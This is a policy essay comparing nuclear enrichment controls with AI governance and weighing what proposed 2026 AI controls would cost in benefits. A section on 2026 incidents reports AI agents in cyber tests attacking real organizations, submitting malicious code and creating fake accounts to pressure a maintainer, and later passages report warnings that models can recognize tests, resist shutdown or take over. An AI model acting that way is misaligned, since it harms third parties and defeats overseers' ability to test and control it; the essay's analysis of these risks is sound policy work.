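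A country saves little by enriching its own uranium. At around $200 per unit of separative work, enrichment for a large reactor costs about $25 million a year, or a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A small country would struggle to enrich uranium for less in its own plant. Having the controlled technology therefore adds little to the benefit of nuclear power, even where that benefit is large.

Importers of enriched uranium have to trust their suppliers. Russia owns over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. The United States banned Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until 2028 because American reactors still depended on it.

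### Forecasts, results and deaths from coal

Eisenhower told the UN that scientists with enough nuclear material would rapidly bring about its "universal, efficient, and economic usage". The following year Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, down from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s. The scientists who advised the American government just after the war had predicted more accurately that atomic power would supplement coal and oil, and that radioactive materials for research would probably be more valuable.

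Supporters of nuclear power argue that fear and excessive regulation kept coal plants running and killed people through air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the reactors the world did build had prevented about 1.8 million deaths. In 2017, the Australian researcher Peter Lang made the most direct estimate of what was lost. He calculated that if the rapid construction and falling costs of the 1960s had continued until 2015, nuclear power would have replaced between 69,000 and 186,000 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal and gas and prevented up to 9.5 million deaths.

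That upper figure implies about 51 deaths per terawatt-hour. A widely used European estimate for coal is about 25, which would reduce the range to between 1.7 and 4.6 million. Gas kills far fewer people than coal. The assumption about construction is also very generous, since few technologies keep their early growth rate for fifty years. A loss of one or two million lives is believable, but no one can establish it confidently.

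Even if the number is right, limits on enrichment explain little of it. The United States could enrich as much uranium as it liked, yet its utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates were high, and construction kept running late, partly because of changing safety rules for reactors. If regulation caused deaths by prolonging coal use, most of the blame belongs to restrictions on civilian reactors, not to controls on enrichment.

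India is the clearest exception. It refused to join the treaty, and suppliers cut off most nuclear trade with it until 2008. By then its reactors were so short of uranium that they ran at about half their capacity. The missing electricity was roughly 14 terawatt-hours a year. At the European death rate for coal power, generating that much from coal would cause about 350 deaths a year. This estimate leaves out any reactors India would have bought from abroad.

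### Iran's claim to enrichment

Iran says Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium. The United States has long answered that the treaty protects peaceful nuclear energy in general and does not guarantee any particular technology. The wording supports neither side fully, because Article IV covers the "production" of nuclear energy but does not specify whether this includes making the fuel.

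Iran's only working nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel, so Iran doesn't need to enrich uranium to operate it. Iran's best argument for enriching its own is that foreign supply can be unreliable. In the 1970s it bought a share in a French enrichment plant, but after the 1979 revolution it never received the fuel.

Earlier compromises didn't last. In 2003 Iran agreed with France, Germany and Britain to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities, but the Carnegie Endowment cites that deal as an example of negotiators hiding disagreements behind vague terms. A much more precise agreement in 2015 let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent under close inspection. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60 percent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

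In talks in early 2026, the Americans offered Iran imported fuel to replace its own enrichment. According to Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026), the White House said it had proposed to lift sanctions, supply fuel and invest in a joint civilian programme if Iran dismantled its enrichment plants. In TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*, the American envoy Steve Witkoff described a less demanding offer, under which Iran would stop enriching for ten years and the United States would pay for the fuel. In Arms Control Today's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, unnamed American officials speak of free fuel "forever". The White House, Witkoff and the unnamed officials all say that Iran refused.

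The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* describes Iran's own proposal, which was to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel planned reactors, with no stockpile of enriched gas. The paper suggests that the American negotiator's poor grasp of the subject helped convince President Trump that Iran wasn't serious. On 28 February, two days after the last talks, the United States and Israel attacked.

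A government that turns down free fuel evidently wants more from enrichment than electricity. It may want the option of a bomb, something to bargain with, or independence from countries that have let it down before. It is unclear from the refusal which of these mattered most. The attack is very unlikely to have made Iran more willing to depend on American fuel.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war. It left enrichment to a later agreement. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump seemed ready to accept a 15-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter one. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* criticizes the memorandum's reference to "Iran's nuclear needs" as a concession to Iran's claimed right to enrich. The negotiators missed their August deadline.

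By November, Iran still had 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as 11 weapons after further enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran insisted on keeping the material in the country. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but inspectors had never seen. In early December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran was ready for talks or war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

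The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it ended the inspections that would give warning of one. The 2026 war also set off that year's fertilizer shock. Enforcing rules against a country that rejects them can therefore do great harm, even if the rules impose little burden while countries accept them.

### The nuclear regime as a model for AI

People who want international control of AI often propose an agency like the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many recommend governing advanced chips roughly as governments control nuclear material. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", copies Eisenhower's bargain. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and limit other countries' access to essential inputs.

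AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes three objections to the nuclear model. AI is useful across the economy, while nuclear technology matters mainly for weapons and some electricity. Governments also can't control any AI input as tightly as enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, rival manufacturers catch up and better algorithms need less computing power. Finally, a country gains enormously from its first bomb, while AI becomes more useful gradually. The commentary suggests that standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization are better models.

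AI's generality, like the comparison with industrialization, is a good reason to expect heavy losses from a ban on AI. It is a weaker objection to the nuclear bargain, which leaves the civilian use open and restricts one step in production. Most people who benefit from AI never train a model, just as most countries with reactors never enrich uranium. They could go on using models run by a few licensed developers. They would lose any improvements that unlicensed developers would have made, and they would also lose control over the supplier, which is Iran's complaint about fuel.

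The commentary also exaggerates the natural scarcity of nuclear inputs. Uranium is fairly common, but enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult and governments restrict the equipment. Advanced chips are scarce for similar reasons. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and concluded that AI agreements might be verifiable if inspectors focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance.

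A more serious problem is that a reactor uses up its fuel, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it indefinitely and run it without the developer. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Low-enriched fuel is also safe to sell because of its physical composition, while developers have no equally reliable way to alter a model so that it can't be misused.

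The commentary acknowledges that its argument about gradual gains would not hold if superintelligence gave its creator a lasting advantage, an idea it calls unproven. But a government considering controls because it fears that outcome can't wait for proof, since by then the advantage would exist.

Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where the technologies differ. It gives them a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of failure and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. This is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an IAEA for AI would work. Many of the works she reviewed are sceptical that it would, because software is hard to monitor, private companies lead the field, and governments disagree about the danger far more than they did after Hiroshima.

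In their review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1946 plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the 1968 treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, the country that leads in AI will struggle to persuade its main rival to accept limits that preserve the lead, however generously it shares the benefits.

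## The benefit argument as made for AI, and the replies

Many opponents of tight controls on AI reject the nuclear comparison because AI has far more civilian uses than enriched uranium. They rely on four claims that are easy to run together:

- AI's benefits are so large that any delay costs lives.
- AI is useful in almost every industry, so a government that controlled it would control much of the economy.
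- Governments would abuse that control.
- People can stop the harm downstream, where someone tries to do damage.

Not everyone who makes one of these claims accepts the others. Writers usually compare AI with nuclear weapons, industrialization, cars, aircraft or the internet, and hardly anyone in the debate mentions ammonia. The comparison with fertilizer is mostly implicit in the idea that a technology this useful should stay unrestricted while governments act against the weapons people make with it.

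### Would slowing AI cost lives?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the first claim bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, every month of delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths.

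The tenth is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. The lives AI would save are mostly a forecast, as the billions fed by ammonia were in 1913. That forecast came true, but Lewis Strauss's promise of electricity too cheap to meter did not. Andreessen also leaves anyone AI might kill out of his argument.

In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times, a Financial Times columnist rejects the broader idea that people must embrace every new technology because growth depends on it. The columnist argues that everyone in a democracy has a right to help decide how to manage dangerous technology. This argument addresses who should decide, but not how much growth they should give up for safety.

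How much people would lose from a delay depends on how quickly AI's benefits reach them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the benefits to spread slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which factories needed a long time to use well. Companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulators before a new capability has much effect. If they are right, people would lose little from a pause of a few months in work on the most capable models, because hospitals and companies would still be learning to use existing models.

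In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the group is right, delaying AI would mean losing more of its benefits, but AI would also be more dangerous because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

### Industrialization or a bomb

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the argument from breadth in March 2026, during a dispute over military AI. The US Department of War had declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let them be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The commentator Ben Thompson compared Anthropic to a private company that had built nuclear weapons and wanted to dictate terms to the military. He thought the government would have every reason to destroy such a company.

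Patel replies in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization, with thousands of uses in every part of the economy. By Thompson's logic, he argues, a government could have seized any factory during the industrial revolution. Industry also produced bombers, poison gas and nuclear weapons, and Patel says societies banned or regulated those particular weapons. He wants governments to treat AI the same way, by banning destructive acts that are also unacceptable when a human does them, such as cyberattacks, and by passing laws to limit their own use of AI.

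Only one of his three weapons, poison gas, clearly fits this history. Governments banned it while leaving the chemical industry free. In 1899 a number of governments agreed not to drop explosives from the air for five years, and some renewed the ban in 1907, but it did not prevent the bombing of cities in two world wars. The laws of war now limit bombing but do not forbid it. With nuclear weapons, governments went further than Patel's rule and restricted enrichment, the core technology.

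Industrial societies also regulated general-purpose machines. In 1852, after a series of deadly explosions, the US Congress required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamboats. In wartime, governments directed whole industries. Patel himself mentions the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

His best reply is that none of these rules gave a government control over all of industry. Restricting enrichment took nothing away from farmers or car makers. The disagreement is therefore about whether training a frontier model is more like running a factory or enriching uranium. Only a few companies can train such a model, as with enrichment, so how much a control hurt everyone else would depend on how much it changed the models they could use.

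Patel's conclusion also depends on his forecast that many companies will compete at every stage of the AI business. He agrees that a company should not be in private hands if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and might take over the world.

### The danger of state control

Patel worries most about a government using AI to control its own people. He estimates that analysing one image every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price of a given level of AI keeps falling tenfold each year, as he assumes, the same surveillance would cost about $300 million two years later.

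He fears that a powerful AI regulator would make this worse, because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs were a mistake. They could also treat a model's refusal to help with surveillance as a dangerous sign of autonomy.

This argument doesn't depend on AI's benefits being large, since it would apply even to a technology of modest value if governments could use it for repression. It also exposes a weakness in Patel's plan, which relies on governments to obey laws against misusing AI. End-use control had the same problem in wartime Germany, where the state itself used the explosives. Patel acknowledges the problem, pointing out that American officials used a secret reading of the law to collect the country's phone records. He calls the need for some regulation the strongest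 objection to his view, and admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that governments would not be tempted to abuse.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think a measure needs stronger justification the more it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They also ask supporters of AI controls to say in advance where they would stop.

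Encryption is the best historical example for people who argue that AI's benefits are too large to restrict it. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Tight control could have deprived the public of large benefits. But the worst harm officials feared from encryption was far less severe than what some researchers fear from AI, and officials could still investigate criminals in other ways.

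Others think AI's power is a reason for more state control. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith agrees with Thompson and argues that no state can let a private company own something that could defeat its army. Torenberg (2026) makes a similar case in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, on the website of Andreessen's investment firm, a16z. He imagines a private company that builds the atomic bomb in 1945 and lets President Truman use it only on the company's terms. He argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's leaders believe, critics of government control must explain who else deserves that power.

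Smith and Torenberg are mainly concerned with who should control AI. A government could take over an AI company and develop the technology faster, so state ownership would not necessarily restrict AI. Germany's government paid to expand Oppau during the First World War because it wanted more ammonia.

### Waiting, and defending downstream

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes most early regulation for a different reason. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent and called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. But he thought nobody yet knew enough about how the technology would work or what kind of business it would become. He thought rules written too early could lock society into the wrong arrangement, such as by targeting rogue AI when the real problem was a few companies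 with too much power.

Ball opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024 but supported a narrower transparency law in 2025. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Ball compared this to bank supervision and suggested using a company's research spending to decide whether the rules applied.

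For bioweapons he favoured several imperfect defences: safeguards in AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and rapid vaccine production. Together, such defences can be very effective. If three independent checks each stopped 90 percent of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. More would succeed if one cause could defeat several checks at once, as an AI agent that helped an attacker at every stage might.

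Ball's warning about lock-in also applies to waiting to restrict a technology. Germany could easily have given up Haber–Bosch ammonia in 1913, but giving it up worldwide today would be a catastrophe. Once people depend on a technology, governments may understand it better but have much less freedom to restrict it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for dealing with harm downstream of the model. They argue that no developer can build a model that is useful but impossible to misuse, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud without making the model worse at writing. They add that attackers can train their own models, so restrictions may mostly take useful tools away from defenders.

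They also doubt that restrictions can last. Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, support this doubt. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, and that restricting access might help for a short time. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have done little about it. The downstream argument is much stronger where defences already exist than where someone still has to pay for them.

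### Optimists who want controls

Few people in the debate expect larger benefits from AI than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of "a hugely better world" if people manage the risks. He lists five risks: AI systems acting on their own, individuals using them for mass destruction, someone using them to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. He rejects the idea that AI will inevitably turn on humanity, but thinks its behaviour is too unpredictable to rule that out.

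In that essay Amodei wanted narrow rules, because regulation can backfire and also binds people who doubt the risks and may be right. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, goes further. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if built badly. It would have independent experts test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model it judged too dangerous.

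Amodei wants less regulation of the *uses* of AI. Drug approval typically takes seven to eight years, and he fears that regulators will be too slow for the new treatments AI helps to discover, so he wants them to prepare faster routes. This is almost the reverse of Patel's plan, which would leave the models unregulated and regulate harmful uses. If slow approval is the main thing keeping new medicines from patients, Amodei's combination of regulated models and faster drug approval could deliver more of AI's medical benefit than an unregulated model and an unreformed drug agency would.

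Patel thinks Anthropic is naive to ask for a regulator when the government has already used unrelated laws against the company. In reply, Amodei would limit the regulator's power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. But one of those dangers, "loss of control", is close to the kind of vague term that worries Patel. Amodei also has a commercial interest in regulation, since a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a new competitor.

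Smith asks why anyone can use an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) when the law forbids private citizens to own a working tank. One possible answer is the benefit argument. A driver can kill many people with a car, but controlling cars as strictly as weapons would devastate the economy. Smith suspects the real reason is that nobody has yet used an agent for a terrible attack. He fears that when someone does, perhaps by getting an agent to obtain a deadly virus, millions could die.

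The car is a poor example of leaving a beneficial technology alone, because drivers need licences and manufacturers have to meet safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply to the virus example that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can control whether or not AI is involved. Smith worries that AI agents will increasingly be able to arrange those things too.

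Others have grown less confident that pursuing the benefits will be safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November 2026 that he and his colleagues had long assumed machines more intelligent than people would be a good thing (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). He now says that nobody knows how to keep them under control.

### Two incidents in 2026

AISI caused the first incident by accident. In July 2026 it ran AI agents on a cybersecurity puzzle 122 times, using several models. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people or organizations outside the test in 10 of the runs. The security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

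In the worst case described by AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

The institute's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a simple misunderstanding about whether the targets were real can't explain all of this behaviour. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

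Anthropic disclosed a separate set of breaches on 30 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. In each test, Claude had to find hidden information on a fictional network. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet (Anthropic). The models were again running without their usual cyber safeguards.

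The rate was about 1 run in 12 for AISI and 1 in 47,000 for Anthropic. The two rates are not comparable, because AISI gave the agents internet access in a single difficult test, while Anthropic counted every run in which a connection was possible. Neither rate measures how often agents with working safeguards would do this in everyday use.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to similar incidents during tests at OpenAI and Meta. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment before OpenAI released it, and found that it attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

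### Can governments separate the harm from the benefit?

Ammonia is dangerous in itself, because it can leak and the fertilizer made from it can explode, as it did at Oppau in 1921. But it becomes a weapon only if soldiers, officials and chemists decide to make it one, and a government can regulate those people.

The agents in the 2026 incidents chose harmful methods while working on tasks people had given them for legitimate reasons. Patel's ban on cyberattacks would not deter anyone in such cases, because nobody involved wanted an attack. A government could make developers or operators liable for harm their agents cause, which would give them a reason to prevent it. That might work well for ordinary damage, but a company can't pay full compensation for harm that exceeds its assets.

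AI therefore has two separability problems. The first resembles ammonia's, because the skill of finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The second is that an agent may do harm that no user asked for. Rules on users can help with the first problem, but the second requires controlling the agent's behavior through its training, safeguards or permissions, which brings regulation much closer to the core technology.

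Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply, which is that the incidents happened in artificial conditions with the safeguards off, and nobody suffered serious harm. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and argue that companies will not give important work to a system that fails in less important settings. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the theft would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". On this view, AISI and Anthropic found faults early enough to fix them, as aircraft makers do in test flights.

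Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to lead to a redesign, but GPT-6 Astra is evidence against this part of the reply. OpenAI released the model even though AISI had found more attempted attacks than in its predecessors. AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block such activity, so the release may have been reasonable, but OpenAI was relying on those filters rather than on a change to the model itself.

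Testing may also become less reliable. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, warned in November 2026 that models can recognize a test and change their behaviour. An unsafe model might therefore pass every test. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he also said a capable system could resist a shutdown by recruiting human allies and confusing the public about whether AI, its developer or the government was to blame. The people running the downstream defences might not know whom to stop.

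### Harm that nobody can undo

Explosives have killed tens of millions of people, but each shell kills only those nearby, and wars end. Even the Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, including those who died of hunger and disease. The survivors could rebuild and change their policy on weapons.

Christiano fears an AI takeover, which would leave no such chance. He defines it as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, can stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that there is a high risk of this within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks that many people would probably die, and that even if they didn't, humans would no longer decide their own future.

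In a later interview, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Hinton has called a 10 percent risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", in the words of Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The first estimate is for humans losing control, which they could survive, and the second is for extinction.

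Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not rely on any of these numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no tested model of how one would happen. They call catastrophic misalignment (AI that disastrously pursues the wrong aims) a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability could be zero and that research might settle the question. They add that a government should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

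This is a serious objection to treating 10 percent as a measurement. But the forecasts of AI's benefits have the same weakness, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody can reliably calculate the losses from restrictions. Anyone who rejects a pause because the risk estimates are guesses therefore can't use guesses about future cures to rule one out. The appeal to freedom also applies to people who consider the danger real, since they can't opt out of it when a company builds the system. Formal models can show how much the conclusion depends on the probability of disaster, but they can't determine that probability.

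Christiano's immediate proposal would restrict much less than a ban on AI. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He argues that a company might later need to slow down for safety, and could hardly do so if a rival had stolen its methods and was racing ahead. He thinks better security would take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve.

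People could keep using existing models during such a pause, so the loss would be a delay in getting better ones. Andreessen's argument applies only to that delay, not to everything AI will ever do. A stronger objection is that competitors might not stop. Open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, so a pause of 6 to 12 months could erase the leading companies' whole advantage in that area. They might lose less of it if competitors depend on copying their methods, which the extra security would prevent. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

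## What AI controls proposed in 2026 would cost in benefits

Most of the AI controls that American politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would let people keep using the models they already have. People would lose the marginal benefit of newer models for as long as a rule delayed them. A rule would put the total benefit of AI at risk only if it also removed existing models. One bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, might do that, depending on how courts read its definition of superintelligence.

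Researchers have begun to measure what AI delivers today. What newer models would add is still mostly a forecast.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a normal working week, and nearly half used it every day.

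It is less clear how much more completed research this produces. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked his team's own first. *Conjecture machines*, by the agent's developer, Google DeepMind, estimates that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years. The team would still have had to prove it in the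 laboratory, so it would not have saved the whole decade.

In software, too, activity has grown faster than results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The order itself may explain part of the increase, since developers could split the same work into more changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

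In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. This measure could miss benefits, because the effect may be growing at companies that already see one, and competition may lead companies to pass savings on to customers.

The evidence is strongest in education, where researchers have run randomized trials. Three trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues. The effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results vary.

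| Trial | What students got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google DeepMind) | Eight weeks with an AI tutor, led by a teacher | Maths scores rose by 0.26, over a year of typical progress |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those without the tutor, which students seldom used |
| A US university, 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues) | Access to a tutor in some sections of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 |

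How a school uses a tutor seems to matter at least as much as whether it has one. A more capable model would not by itself get students in Tennessee to open the program.

### Cures and other forecasts

People who oppose controls usually have much larger benefits in mind than these, above all cures for diseases. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The company calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI in its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

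So the benefit to patients is still a forecast, though it is based on a real drug. Limits on new frontier models could not delay this drug, because Insilico has already discovered it. The discovery also did not depend on today's general-purpose models, since the company was testing the drug in people in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Future cures might depend on general-purpose models, particularly if better ones can design and run experiments and so relieve the bottleneck in testing.

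The controls proposed in 2026 would affect these benefits very differently. Nobody has measured their effects, so the entries below are judgements based on what each control would forbid.

| Proposal | What continues | What people lose or wait for | What they can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one use | All other uses | The banned use | People or other software |
| Outside evaluation | Existing models | New models, for a short time | The previous model |
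| Approval before release | Existing models | New models during review, and any that the government refuses | The previous model, or a competitor's |
| Limit on the pace of progress | Existing models | Benefits that need much better models, with a growing delay | Cheaper models of today's ability |
| Superintelligence ban, read narrowly | Existing models | Advanced models during a pause, and superintelligence permanently | Existing and specialised models |
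| Superintelligence ban, read broadly | Weaker models | Today's best models as well | Weaker and specialised models |

### Bans on particular uses

In December 2026 the European Union began to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Image generators remain legal, so the ban is an end-use control, the kind Dwarkesh Patel prefers. Filters that enforce the ban may sometimes block a legitimate medical or artistic picture, but it seems unlikely that people would lose any other benefit they value.

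School bans are harder to judge. The two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These students may lose a lot if they would have used AI as the pupils in Sierra Leone did, but the restrictions could raise their grades if they would have used it as the university students did. The trials don't establish which is more likely, but they do show that the marginal benefit of a popular technology can be negative for some users.

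### Outside evaluation

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models before release. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. Users would therefore never wait past the deadline for a new model because of the tests. The institute worries that an understaffed agency would keep missing the deadline, so the tests would protect no one.

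The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, relies on private inspectors. The July version required each very large developer to hire a licensed verification organization and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

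Audits need not delay a model if inspectors work while the developer is training it. Their main drawbacks are the expense, the engineers' time they take and the risk that trade secrets leak. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft of the bill, which set a penalty of $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on training. Limiting the duty to very large developers spares the small competitors that could least afford it.

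Much of this cost will arise even if Congress does nothing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so a law requiring audits would add only the cost of anything it required beyond that.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would go further by requiring a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. But Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that AI "undoubtedly holds great opportunity for scientific advancement".

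The lost benefits would depend mostly on how long reviews took. If each review took two months and developers could submit a model as soon as they finished it, users would always be two months behind, but the delay would not add up from one model to the next. The delay would grow if reviewers couldn't keep up or if every minor update needed a new review. If reviews took as long as drug approvals often do, each model would be obsolete before anyone could use it, and most of its benefit would be lost.

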